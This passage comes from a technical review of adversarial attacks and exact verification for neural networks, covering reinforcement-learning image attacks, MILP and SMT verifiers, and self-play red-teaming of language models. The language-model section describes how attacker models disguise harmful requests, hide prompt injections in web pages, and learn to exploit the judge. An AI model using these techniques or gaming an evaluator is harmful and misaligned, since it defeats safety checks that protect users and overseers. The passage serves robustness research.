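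On text, Kwiatkowska and Zhang's overview follows the other half of the 2020 pairing and reports results from straight-line bounds. These show that standard networks are so sensitive to word substitution that certifying them may be unworkable. The overview also cites evidence that networks trained to withstand substitutions still fail when a sentence's grammar or meaning changes. Kwiatkowska and Zhang favour testing whether a network can handle negation and sarcasm, for example, where the distance between word vectors is little use.

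Work on motion has continued without the game. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) addresses what it calls an open problem, verifying image networks against camera movement. For flat scenes such as road markings and traffic signs, it derives an exact formula for how each pixel value depends on the camera's position and angle, then encloses those values between linear bounds. The video program lacked such a formula linking motion to pixels. A camera's position and angle can be described with six numbers, compared with the 200,704 flow positions in a five-frame video.

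## Attack policies trained by reinforcement learning

SafeCV and DeepGame search each picture from scratch, without training a policy. Later attacks train a neural network or a probability distribution to choose the moves, using the rewards to adjust it. Against an image classifier this is still a one-player game, because the classifier doesn't change. As with tree search, a win gives an upper bound on the safe radius. For language models, researchers also train the network under attack, as a second player. Under the premises of a theorem about that game, the network is safe against every attack. This would be the counterpart of a lower bound, but current training doesn't meet those premises.

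### RLAB: a policy that carries over to new pictures

Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues trained an attack policy called RLAB in *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025). It divides an image into 2-by-2-pixel patches and distorts a few of them at each step until the classifier's answer changes. The user chooses the kind of distortion, such as noise, blur or a change in brightness.

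The state records how sensitive the classifier is to each patch. The program ranks the patches by how much the confidence in the correct class changes when it distorts a patch or restores one that it distorted earlier. The state also includes the current confidences and the L2 distance from the original over the last four steps.

An action sets how many patches to distort, from 1 to 8, and how many to restore, which must be a smaller number, so there are only 36 possible actions. The program takes the patches from the top of the two rankings, so the policy learns only how many to distort and restore at each step.

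The reward is the rise in a quantity called probability dilution, divided by the L2 distance that the step adds. If the network has confidence p in the correct class and q in the only other class, the dilution is

1/ln(1/q) − 1/ln(1/p).

This is about −99 when p is 0.99, −9 when p is 0.9, and 0 when p is 0.5. For the same added distance, lowering the confidence from 99% to 90% gives ten times the reward of lowering it from 90% to 50%, where the answer is about to change. Even a policy that earns the highest possible reward may not find the nearest adversarial example.

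The policy is a dueling deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward from each action. Sarkar and colleagues trained it on 80% of the validation pictures and tested it on the other 20%, so what it learns carries over between pictures.

The RLAB paper presents restoring patches as a substitute for tree search that needs less computation. A tree search looks several moves ahead to avoid mistakes, while RLAB can undo a mistake later. SafeCV often could not. But RLAB ranks patches one at a time, so it can miss two changes that work only together.

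### What RLAB counts as a query

On 1,000 ImageNet images, RLAB fooled the classifier ResNet-50 every time, with an average of 178 queries and an average L2 distance of 2.48. The closest competitor was LeBA, which also trains a substitute network and took 178.7 queries. Among attacks that involve no training, Pixle, which rearranges pixels, took 341 queries and succeeded 98% of the time, while Square Attack, a random search that adds coloured squares, took 401 and succeeded 99.8% of the time.

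RLAB's lead was larger when the attack had to produce a particular wrong class. On Inception-v3 it took 180 queries, compared with 1,112 for Square Attack. All the networks attacked, including VGG-16, were convolutional.

These query counts probably leave out most of the computation. A 224-by-224-pixel image contains 12,544 patches, and measuring each patch's effect separately takes one classifier run per patch. Sarkar and colleagues describe this analysis as a single parallel operation that takes a few cycles on a graphics processor. Their algorithm allows 3,500 steps, which equals the query budget, so a "query" seems to be one step.

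If the program measures the sensitivities once per picture, as in the pseudocode, the true count is at least 12,544 runs, or 70 times the published average. If it measures them at every step, as the text describes, the count is about 2.2 million. An attacker using an online service that charges per picture would have to pay for all of these runs. The network's owner can run them cheaply, but also has the weights and could use a white-box attack.

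The average also excludes training steps. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, so one pass through 80% of them, at 178 steps each, takes about 7 million steps.

### RIBA: a new agent for every picture

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) describes RIBA, an attack that needs no training in advance and carries nothing over from one picture to the next. The state is the picture, which never changes. An action is a complete perturbation, a change to all the pixel values at once, and every play ends after one action. The program scales each perturbation to fit within the permitted L∞ distance.

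The reward is the logarithm of the network's highest confidence in a wrong class minus the logarithm of its confidence in the correct class. When softmax computes the confidences, this equals the difference between the two classes' scores, so the reward is the margin with its sign reversed. It becomes positive when the network's answer changes. Without the logarithms, the average number of queries in a test on 200 pictures rose from 107 to 579. Krone and colleagues explain that the logarithm amplifies small changes in the network's output.

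RIBA has two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor stores a mean for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, along with a spread, and uses these to draw random perturbations. The critic is a network with six hidden neurons that learns to predict the reward of a perturbation. After each query, the program updates the critic 40 times on past results, then updates the actor 120 times. The actor's updates use the critic's predictions, which saves queries. Once the attack succeeds, the program discards the actor and the critic.

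The comparison with Square Attack covers two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which splits an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. The attacks could change an image by an L∞ distance of at most 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet.

| Network | RIBA, success | RIBA, average queries | RIBA, median | Square Attack, success | Square Attack, average queries | Square Attack, median |
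|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 100% | 107 | 50 | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 99.2% | 239 | 66 | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 100% | 311 | 79 | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |

Learning gave a clear advantage only on ResNet-18, the network on which Krone and colleagues had tuned RIBA's settings. On the vision transformer, RIBA had a lower median query count than Square Attack but a much higher average, so its hardest pictures must have taken more queries. On Inception-v3 it was the other way round, with RIBA averaging 2,069 queries on the hardest 5% of pictures and Square Attack 2,779. Krone and colleagues suggest that Square Attack's starting pattern, designed for convolutional networks, works less well on transformers.

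RIBA can also test several perturbations at once. With batches of eight, it called the ResNet-18 network 24 times instead of 107, but the number of altered pictures rose to about 190.

Like RLAB, *Adversarial Agents* (2025) trains a policy first. It trains its agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, then applies them to ResNet-50, VGG-16 and ViT-B/16. The reinforcement-learning attack in *Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Pixel Attacks* (2025) changes only a few scattered pixels and also targets object detectors.

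### Why a reward that stops rising proves nothing

In all these attacks, the classifier is part of the environment. It always returns the same scores for the same picture and doesn't adapt to the attacker. Each attack is therefore a Markov decision process, in which one player acts and fixed rules determine the next state and the reward.

Each successful attack gives an upper bound on a picture's safe radius. RIBA succeeded on all 9,498 CIFAR-10 pictures that ResNet-18 classifies correctly, so each of them has a safe radius below 8/255. An exact solver could add only how far below 8/255 each radius is.

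A failed attack gives no lower bound on the smallest margin in the region, even if training has run until the reward no longer improves. If RIBA's best reward so far is −0.04, the smallest margin is at most 0.04, but a proof of safety has to show that it is greater than 0.

The two-input network from the first section shows how training can get stuck. Suppose the agent searches within L∞ distance 0.2 of (0.4, 0.4) and has settled on (0.6, 0.5). Class B scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 there and class A scores 0.34, so the reward is −0.04. Decreasing x1 lowers the reward, and x1 is already at its maximum. Changing x2 slightly makes no difference, because one ReLU's output rises as much as the other's falls. The reward has therefore converged, but the same region contains an adversarial example, (0.6, 0.2), with a reward of 0.06.

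Krone and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 network that adversarial training had made more robust. RIBA succeeded on 18 of 100 pictures, and so did PGD, a white-box attack that follows gradients. The other 82 pictures remain undecided.

An experiment with RLAB shows that a failed attack can make a network look more robust than it is. Sarkar and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network on RLAB's adversarial examples and tested it with two other attacks on the same 1,000 pictures. SimBA, a random search, fooled the network on 7.8% of them, and Square Attack fooled it on 51.6%. For more than 40% of the 1,000 pictures, therefore, SimBA failed and Square Attack succeeded.

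### Two language models that train against each other

Requests to a language model have no natural distance between them, so the safe radius has no direct counterpart. The question is instead whether any request leads to a harmful reply.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) have one model play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to look innocent and harmless requests to look suspicious. The defender replies to the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A judge, another trained model, then decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the defender refused.

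The defender earns reward for harmless replies, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The game includes harmless requests because a defender could otherwise win by refusing everything. The attacker's reward is the same with the opposite sign, which makes this part of the game zero-sum. Further rewards encourage output in the required format and encourage the attacker to preserve the original intent.

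This method, Self-RedTeam, made models harder to attack. For Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection fell from 74.2% to 37.2%. Training the defender on a fixed set of attacks lowered the rate only to 50.5%. The model trained with Self-RedTeam still answered 96.9% of disguised harmless requests, compared with 99.2% before training.

### What the equilibrium theorem proves

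Liu and colleagues prove that if the two players reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own policy, the defender's reply to every possible request is safe. They assume that a harmful reply scores −1, a safe reply scores at least 0, and the defender can always refuse.

In equilibrium, no request gets a harmful reply. If some request y did, the attacker could hold the defender to −1 by sending y every time, so the defender's equilibrium score could be at most −1. But the defender could raise its score to at least 0 by refusing everything, so the players would not be in equilibrium.

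Liu and colleagues train on a game with added constraints. The attacker must remain able to write harmless requests, and the defender must not refuse them. They say the theorem applies to this game unchanged, but its proof uses a defender that refuses everything and an attacker that always sends y, and the constraints exclude both. The proof can be repaired by having the attacker replace just one harmful request with y, or the defender change only its reply to y. This works if the constraints allow the replacement and every request has a permitted safe reply.

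Another gap is that language models choose their replies at random. Suppose a helpful, harmless reply scores 1, a refusal 0 and a harmful reply −1. A defender that answers a request y helpfully half the time and harmfully half the time averages 0 on it. If the attacker can already hold the defender to 0 with a different request, it gains nothing by sending y. As long as the attacker never sends y, the defender gains nothing by improving its replies to y. The two policies are then in a Nash equilibrium, even though half of the defender's replies to y are harmful.

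*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that the earlier theorem guarantees safety only on average. It uses a stricter condition, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives the best possible reply to every request, including those the attacker never sends. Every reply the defender might give is then safe. However, a language model normally gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so it can't meet this condition exactly.

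### Whether training reaches an equilibrium

The theorem assumes an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. Wen and colleagues call their stricter equilibrium generally intractable to compute for large language models, and they approximate it by training the attacker and the defender in turn.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) proves that its version of the game has exactly one equilibrium, but only for tabular policies, which store a separate entry for every request. In a neural network, changing the reply to one request also changes the replies to others. The game also penalises each player for moving away from its original model, so even a perfect defender still gives some harmful replies. With the paper's penalty weight of 0.1, if a harmful reply earns a reward 1 lower than a harmless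 one, the ratio of harmful to harmless replies falls by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

Using one model for both roles causes a further difficulty, because an equilibrium depends on what each player could gain by changing alone, but an update to shared weights changes both players. Wen et al. and Paulus et al. therefore train two separate models.

Liu and colleagues report that almost 100% of the defender's replies became harmless during training. They take this as a sign that the defender was approaching the safe region, but a weak attacker would produce the same result. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) addresses this problem by training the attacker in advance, so that the defender doesn't dominate.

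Wen and colleagues also say their game settles into an equilibrium. After the game, however, a multi-turn attack, spread over several messages, succeeded on 85.4% of harmful requests, down from 94.9% before it. Either the players had not reached an equilibrium of the full game, or their attacker could not write the requests that worked.

An equilibrium is hard to confirm because doing so requires showing that no attacker can do better, and therefore that no request gets a harmful reply, which is what the theorem was supposed to prove.

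### Attacks that the attacker can't write

The proof also requires an attacker that could send any request y, however unusual. In practice, an attacker learns to send only a limited range of requests. Liu and colleagues sorted a trained attacker's attacks into 35 known tactics and found them as varied as if it had used 4.6 tactics equally often. An attacker trained against a fixed defender was less varied, using a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks.

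Paulus and colleagues use a penalty to keep their attacker close to readable language. To measure what happens outside that range, they tested the defender, based on Qwen2.5-7B, with three attacks that adapt to their target. PAIR and TAP write readable requests, while GCG uses the model's gradients to build text that often makes no sense.

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Defender of Paulus and colleagues |
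|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

Their defender was far better than Self-RedTeam's against readable attacks, which resemble those it had trained on, and slightly worse against GCG.

### A judge that makes mistakes

In the theorem, a reply is "safe" if the judge scores it at least 0. If the judge fails to detect a kind of harm, the defender can still cause that harm at a perfect equilibrium.

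The rewards that Liu and colleagues use make this worse for well-disguised requests. If the judge mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, the defender loses reward for a harmful reply but gains some for not refusing. If the two amounts are equal, the total is 0. A harmless answer would still earn more, but a score of 0 no longer shows that a reply was safe.

When Paulus and colleagues had their judge score replies one at a time instead of comparing pairs, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on the trained defender rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. The rewards during training had looked better, though the two judging methods are not directly comparable. The researchers conclude that single scores are easier to exploit than paired comparisons.

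Liu and colleagues argue that their gains don't depend on the judge. Training with a different judge improved 8 of 11 measures further, and attacks also succeeded less often when other models judged them. But when two other groups tested the released Self-RedTeam version of Qwen2.5-7B, one of the gains almost disappeared. The table gives attack success rates before and after training. Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard as the judge, while Paulus and colleagues used GPT-4o.

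| Test | Liu and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, disguised requests | 30.3% → 17.9% | 36.5% → 25.5% | 38.6% → 22.0% |
| WildJailbreak, disguised requests | 86.4% → 48.9% | 70.1% → 44.2% | 69.6% → 41.1% |
| DAN | 39.0% → 22.2% | 32.7% → 32.3% | 36.3% → 36.3% |

All three evaluations found gains on the first two tests. On DAN, a collection of attacks shared online, only Liu and colleagues found an improvement, although they cite DAN as evidence that doesn't depend on a judge. The released model may also differ from the one in their table, so the judge may not explain the whole discrepancy.

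### Self-play at OpenAI

OpenAI trained the attacker GPT-Red in the largest published run of this kind, using about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent production models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads during a task, such as a web page.

In smaller experiments, defenders that trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those that trained against a fixed one. But with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses. Their attackers also learned to exploit the judge by writing requests for which a reasonable reply technically breaks a rule.

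OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In an exercise with tasks new to both models, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded. On other test sets, with kinds of attack or task it had not trained on, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, though some errors in these tests come from ambiguous grading.

The equilibrium theorem would not cover GPT-5.6 even if GPT-Red's training had converged, because GPT-5.6 was not a defender in that game. The 4% is the success rate of one attacker. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved" and note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't generate.

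## Exact solvers on small networks: measuring how far attacks miss the nearest adversarial example

An attack gives an upper bound on the safe radius, but not how far that bound is from the true value. On a small network, an exact solver can compute the safe radius, so researchers can measure the difference.

The results for gradient-based attacks are mixed. On networks with up to about 80,000 parameters, the best of seven attacks overestimated the safe radius by only 2% to 4% on average. But in another test, one standard attack failed on 43% of the images that could have been attacked successfully. None of these studies includes a game-based search, so they provide only indirect evidence about SafeCV and DeepGame.

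### Four cases for the two-input network

The two-input network outputs class B when ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.9) + ReLU(x1 − x2) is at least 0.34, and the input to protect is (0.4, 0.4). For each on/off combination of the two ReLUs, a small linear program searches for the input nearest to (0.4, 0.4) that produces that combination and is classified as B.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | B's score | Nearest adversarial example | L∞ distance |
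|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | none | none |
| on | off | x1 + x2 − 0.9 | (0.62, 0.62) | 0.22 |
| off | on | x1 − x2 | (0.57, 0.23) | 0.17 |
| on | on | 2·x1 − 0.9 | (0.62, 0.40) | 0.22 |

The safe radius is the smallest of these distances, 0.17. The four cases cover every possible input, so no adversarial example is closer.

### Settling several cases at once

A network with hundreds of ReLUs has too many cases to check one by one, so a solver uses branch and bound. It splits one ReLU at a time and tries to settle each half with bound propagation before splitting it further.

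Suppose the solver has to decide whether radius 0.16 is safe, so that both inputs lie between 0.24 and 0.56. Without any split, the straight-line limits described earlier show only that B scores at most 0.43. That is more than 0.34, so they prove nothing. The solver then splits on the first ReLU:

- If it is off, B scores at most x1 − x2, which cannot exceed 0.32.
- If it is on, x1 + x2 is at least 0.9, so neither input can be below 0.34. The difference x1 − x2 then lies between −0.22 and 0.22. Over this narrower range the straight line for the second ReLU is lower, and B scores at most 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.79, which cannot exceed 0.33.

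Both limits are below 0.34, so the radius is safe, and the solver needed two cases instead of four.

The order of the splits affects how many cases the solver has to check. If it starts with the second ReLU, it can settle the half where that ReLU is off, but in the other half the limit is still 0.43, so it has to split the first ReLU as well, which makes three cases. In a large network, a poor choice can produce exponentially many extra cases, as Swisa and Katz (2025) explain in *Learning to Split*.

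### A ReLU as four inequalities

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, translate the whole network into a form that general-purpose optimisation software can solve. A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables may only take whole-number values. Take a ReLU with input z and output y, and suppose that z lies between l (below 0) and u (above 0). Tjeng and colleagues add a switch a, which is either 0 or 1, and require:

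- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a is 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0. If a is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. The switch therefore records whether the ReLU is off or on. A ReLU that is always off or always on within the region needs no switch.

The software first lets each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. The last two inequalities then combine into y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the same straight line that bound propagation uses. If this easier problem has no solution, the region contains no adversarial example. Otherwise the software sets one switch to 0 and then to 1 and solves both versions, so this method is also branch and bound.

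The same program can also minimise the distance, which avoids testing one radius after another. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) do this in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* to create test cases with known answers. For each rival class, they solve one program to find the smallest L∞ change at which the rival's score equals the correct class's score. The smallest of these changes is the safe radius.

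### Reluplex and reusable dead ends

Reluplex instead uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines true-or-false logic with methods for a particular kind of mathematics, here linear arithmetic. As Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) explain in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Reluplex takes the network and the region as linear equations and ReLU constraints, and tries to prove that no input in the region gets a different class.

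Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs. At first it ignores the ReLU constraints, so a trial solution may contain a ReLU with input −0.1 and output 0.2. Reluplex repairs this by changing one of the two numbers, then adjusts the other variables until the linear equations hold again. It splits a ReLU into cases only if the repairs keep failing.

Carlini and colleagues find the safe radius by running Reluplex in the halving procedure from the first section until the interval is shorter than 0.001. Each run normally reuses nothing from earlier runs. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) avoid some of the repeated work by treating each ReLU's on/off state as a true-or-false variable and recording the combinations the solver has ruled out, so later runs can skip them.

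In the two-input network at radius 0.2, for instance, no adversarial example has the second ReLU off, because B then scores at most 0.3. This is also true at every smaller radius, so a later run at a smaller radius can skip that half of the search. The solver can't reuse the rule at larger radii. Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and it made verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

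### Undecided ReLUs and solving time

Tjeng and colleagues counted the undecided ReLUs. The table gives the average counts for five MNIST networks, with input changes of up to 0.1 in L∞ distance. It also lists how many of the nine rival classes the solver could rule out from the bounds alone.

| Network | ReLUs | Undecided ReLUs | Rival classes ruled out | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
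| Convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 |
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 |
| Two hidden layers, adversarial training | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| One hidden layer, certified training by another method | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 |

The slowest network has only 500 ReLUs, but more than half of them are undecided. The first two networks have the same architecture, and the adversarially trained one took almost 40 times as long.

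Tight limits on each ReLU's input shorten the search by settling whether many ReLUs are on or off, and by bringing the straight lines closer to the ReLUs that remain undecided. Computing tight limits takes time, so Tjeng and colleagues start with a fast method that combines the limits from the previous layer. They use the slower linear programs only for ReLUs that are still undecided.

They tested the effect of each feature by removing one at a time on the first network in the table. When the solver used linear programs from the start, the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 7.8 seconds. When it computed the limits for all possible images instead of just those within distance 0.1, the time rose to 58 seconds. The largest increase came from a seemingly minor change, replacing l and u in the four inequalities with −M and M, where M is the larger of the two in absolute value. Some earlier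 solvers had done this, and it raised the average to 4,598 seconds, more than an hour.

With all these features, the solver usually needs little searching. On the first network, it settled over 95% of the images without splitting any ReLUs.

The largest network in the study was a residual network for CIFAR-10 with 107,496 ReLUs, of which about 1,900 were undecided on average. The solver took 15 seconds per image and reached its 20-minute limit on 0.31% of images. But this network misclassifies 73% of its test images without any attack, so the result shows that exact solvers can handle a network of this size but leaves open whether they can handle an accurate one.

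Solving time also depends on the weights. On the slowest network in the table, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second to zero. The average time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, while the error rate on ordinary images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack against the optimum

Carlini and colleagues were the first to compare an attack's distances with exact minimum distances. Their MNIST network had three layers of 24 neurons and about 20,000 weights, and it was 97% accurate. They took ten images and tried to make the network misclassify each as each of the nine other digits, for a total of 90 runs. In each run, the Carlini-Wagner attack found an adversarial example, and Reluplex then searched for the nearest one. They repeated this for a second network with adversarial training and for two distance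 measures.

The table covers only the runs that Reluplex finished. The last column is the average of each run's improvement, so it can't be calculated directly from the average distances.

| Network and distance | Finished runs | Attack's distance | Minimum distance | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
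| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

For L∞ distance, the attack came fairly close to the optimum in the runs that finished. The second row has only six finished runs, too few to conclude anything. But Reluplex mostly finished when there was an adversarial example nearby. On the ordinary network, the attack's average L∞ distance was 0.042 in the finished runs and 0.063 over all 90, so it must have been about 0.078 in the unfinished ones. The attack's error on those unfinished runs is unknown.

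Some errors were larger than the averages. In many runs, the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found. For an image of a 9, the difference was between 21% and 47%, depending on the target digit.

Carlini and colleagues found that the attack missed the nearest adversarial example in these cases because gradient descent started off away from it and ended at a more distant one. Gradient descent takes each step in whichever direction looks best locally. When the researchers first moved the image slightly towards the nearest example, the attack found it. Random first steps didn't help much, so restarting the attack may not fix the problem.

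The exact distances also show that adversarial training made this network safer on average, not just harder to attack. In the 35 runs that finished for both networks, the average minimum distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack alone would have given a factor of 4.3, but confirming that this estimate was close required the exact distances. In 7 of the 35 runs, adversarial training brought the nearest adversarial example closer, by 12.8% on average.

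### Vulnerable images that PGD misses

Users often want to know how many images are safe within a fixed distance, and a small error in distance can change that count a lot. Tjeng and colleagues measured this effect for PGD, the gradient attack that RIBA matched on an adversarially trained network. They tested four networks with the 4,804-ReLU architecture, each trained to resist changes of a different size. On all four, the solver determined whether each of the 10,000 test images was safe, taking 3.5 to 7.3 seconds per image on average.

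The error rates below include images that a network misclassifies without any attack. The last column excludes those images and gives the share of the remaining vulnerable images on which PGD failed.

| L∞ limit | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
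| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At the largest limit, the network appears to withstand attacks on 61% of the images when tested with PGD, but the true figure is 51%.

PGD mostly failed on images whose safe radius was just below the limit. Such an image has few adversarial examples within the permitted distance, so fewer starting points lead to one. With a limit of 0.4, even an attack that overestimated every safe radius by 5% would miss all the images with a radius between 0.381 and 0.4.

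Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network whose adversarial examples lie just inside the limit. Such a network would look robust under PGD without being robust. In their analysis by distance, they ran PGD from only one random starting point per image, and more attempts would probably find more of the missing examples.

### Seven attacks on the same images

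*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) reports the largest comparison. It used about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 18 networks, with three architectures per dataset each trained in three ways. The networks had between 1,900 and 80,000 parameters and at most 1,800 ReLUs. Marro and Lombardi had to accept low accuracy to keep the solver's task manageable, between 84% and 96% on MNIST and between 32% and 56% on CIFAR-10.

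They ran seven attacks, including one that only adds random noise, on every image and then computed the exact L∞ distance to the nearest adversarial example with MIPVerify, the program by Tjeng and colleagues. The table shows how much each attack overestimated the safe radius, averaged over the networks.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| Fast gradient sign method, a single gradient step | 44% | 32% |
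| DeepFool | 22% | 6% |
| Brendel-Bethge | 19% | 509% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 18% | 11% |
| PGD | 11% | 19% |
| Basic iterative method | 11% | 20% |
| Nearest result of all seven | 4.1% | 2.2% |

No attack was the best on both collections. But the attacks failed on different images, so taking the nearest result from all seven gave a much smaller error than any single attack. This combined error ranged from 0.3% to 8.8%, depending on the network. For 98% of the CIFAR-10 images and 80% of the MNIST images, it was less than 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store.

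More computation didn't always reduce the error. The Brendel-Bethge attack's error on CIFAR-10 was 509% with settings meant to make it stronger and 51% with faster ones. For the combination of all seven attacks, the faster settings gave almost the same accuracy, with errors of 4.7% and 2.0%. Those attacks took about eight hours on a desktop computer, while the whole study, including the exact solutions and test runs, took about 45,000 processor-core hours.

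The comparison leaves out the images that MIPVerify couldn't solve to full precision within the time limits, which were up to two hours for the main run. These were 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases on average, but 44% on one CIFAR-10 network. If attacks also do worse on images that are hard for the solver, the true errors are larger than the published ones.

Marro and Lombardi also tried to correct the attacks' overestimates. The exact safe radius was almost a linear function of the distance to the adversarial examples the attacks found, so they fitted a formula to some of the images and tested it on the rest. They designed one version to exceed the true radius on only 1% of images. In 35 of 36 tests on held-out images, it exceeded the true radius on about 1% of images, and in the other test on 4%.

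A corrected estimate like this is useful for monitoring a network, but it isn't a lower bound, because it is wrong for some images and doesn't show which ones. Fitting the formula also requires exact answers for the same network, so the estimate can't replace the solver on networks too large to solve exactly.

### Exact answers for a few pixels

All these measurements use L∞ or L1 distance, but SafeCV and DeepGame scored their attacks by the number of changed pixels, the L0 distance. Exact verification is harder to set up for L0 because the solver must also consider which pixels change.

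An MNIST image has about 80 million groups of three pixels and 15.6 billion groups of four. If a verifier could check one group per millisecond, checking every group of three would take 22 hours, every group of four about six months, and every group of five 77 years.

Calzone (Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen, SPLASH 2023) avoids most of these checks by using proofs for larger sets of pixels, as described earlier for CoVerD. A set of 50 pixels contains 230,300 groups of four, so about 68,000 such sets could in theory cover all 15.6 billion groups. A real covering needs more because the sets overlap.

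If the proof for a set fails, Calzone covers that set with smaller ones and tries again. The sets can shrink until they contain only as many pixels as the attacker may change. An exact solver must then check them, which makes the method complete. Calzone can handle up to five changed pixels. It typically takes a few minutes per image, but the hardest cases take hours.

CoVerD, the program from *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, chooses its sets more efficiently than the earlier method. It raises the limit to six pixels and is up to 5.1 times as fast on average.

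Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, made CoVerD faster by improving its bound propagation. For example, if five pixels can raise a linear upper bound on a rival class's score by 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, changing all five raises it by 1.2. But an attacker who may change only two pixels can raise it by at most 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Adding the largest contributions, one for each pixel the attacker may change, gives the exact maximum of a linear function over all permitted changes.

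A simpler method would replace the permitted changes with a region similar to an L1 ball. In high dimensions this region has almost the same volume as the convex hull of the permitted changes. It still gives a worse limit, because its sharp corners stick out far but contain almost no volume. That limit is twice the largest contribution, or 1.0 in the example.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested the new limits on fully connected and convolutional networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. The limits made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tasks, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

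### Where this leaves SafeCV and DeepGame

Marro and Lombardi knew of only one earlier evaluation similar to theirs, by Carlini and colleagues. Neither evaluation includes SafeCV or DeepGame, so how far these programs' adversarial examples are from the optimum must be estimated from indirect evidence.

The rerun by Wu and colleagues gives a lower bound on SafeCV's error. On MNIST, DeepGame changed 6.11 pixels on average, so the true minimum average can't be higher than that. If both averages cover the same images, SafeCV changed at least 4.6 times as many pixels as necessary. On CIFAR-10, where DeepTRE had the lowest average (2.62 pixels), the same comparison gives a factor of at least 3.5.

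By the same reasoning, DeepGame's CIFAR-10 average of 2.86 is at least 9% too high. On MNIST it had the lowest average of the six programs, so the comparison gives no lower bound on its error there. The small errors of gradient attacks for L∞ distance don't help estimate that error either, since minimising the largest change to any pixel is a different problem from minimising the number of changed pixels.

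An exact test of DeepGame looks feasible, because it wouldn't require computing every safe radius from scratch. If DeepGame fools a network by changing three pixels, a verifier only has to show that no change to two pixels would do the same. Given DeepGame's averages, the verifier would typically have to rule out changes to one or two pixels on CIFAR-10 and to five or six on MNIST, which is within the range that CoVerD has handled. The running time on DeepGame's networks is uncertain, because it depends on how many pixels bound propagation can prove safe at once.

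## The 2026 verification competition: exact solvers on residual networks, VGG-16 and vision transformers

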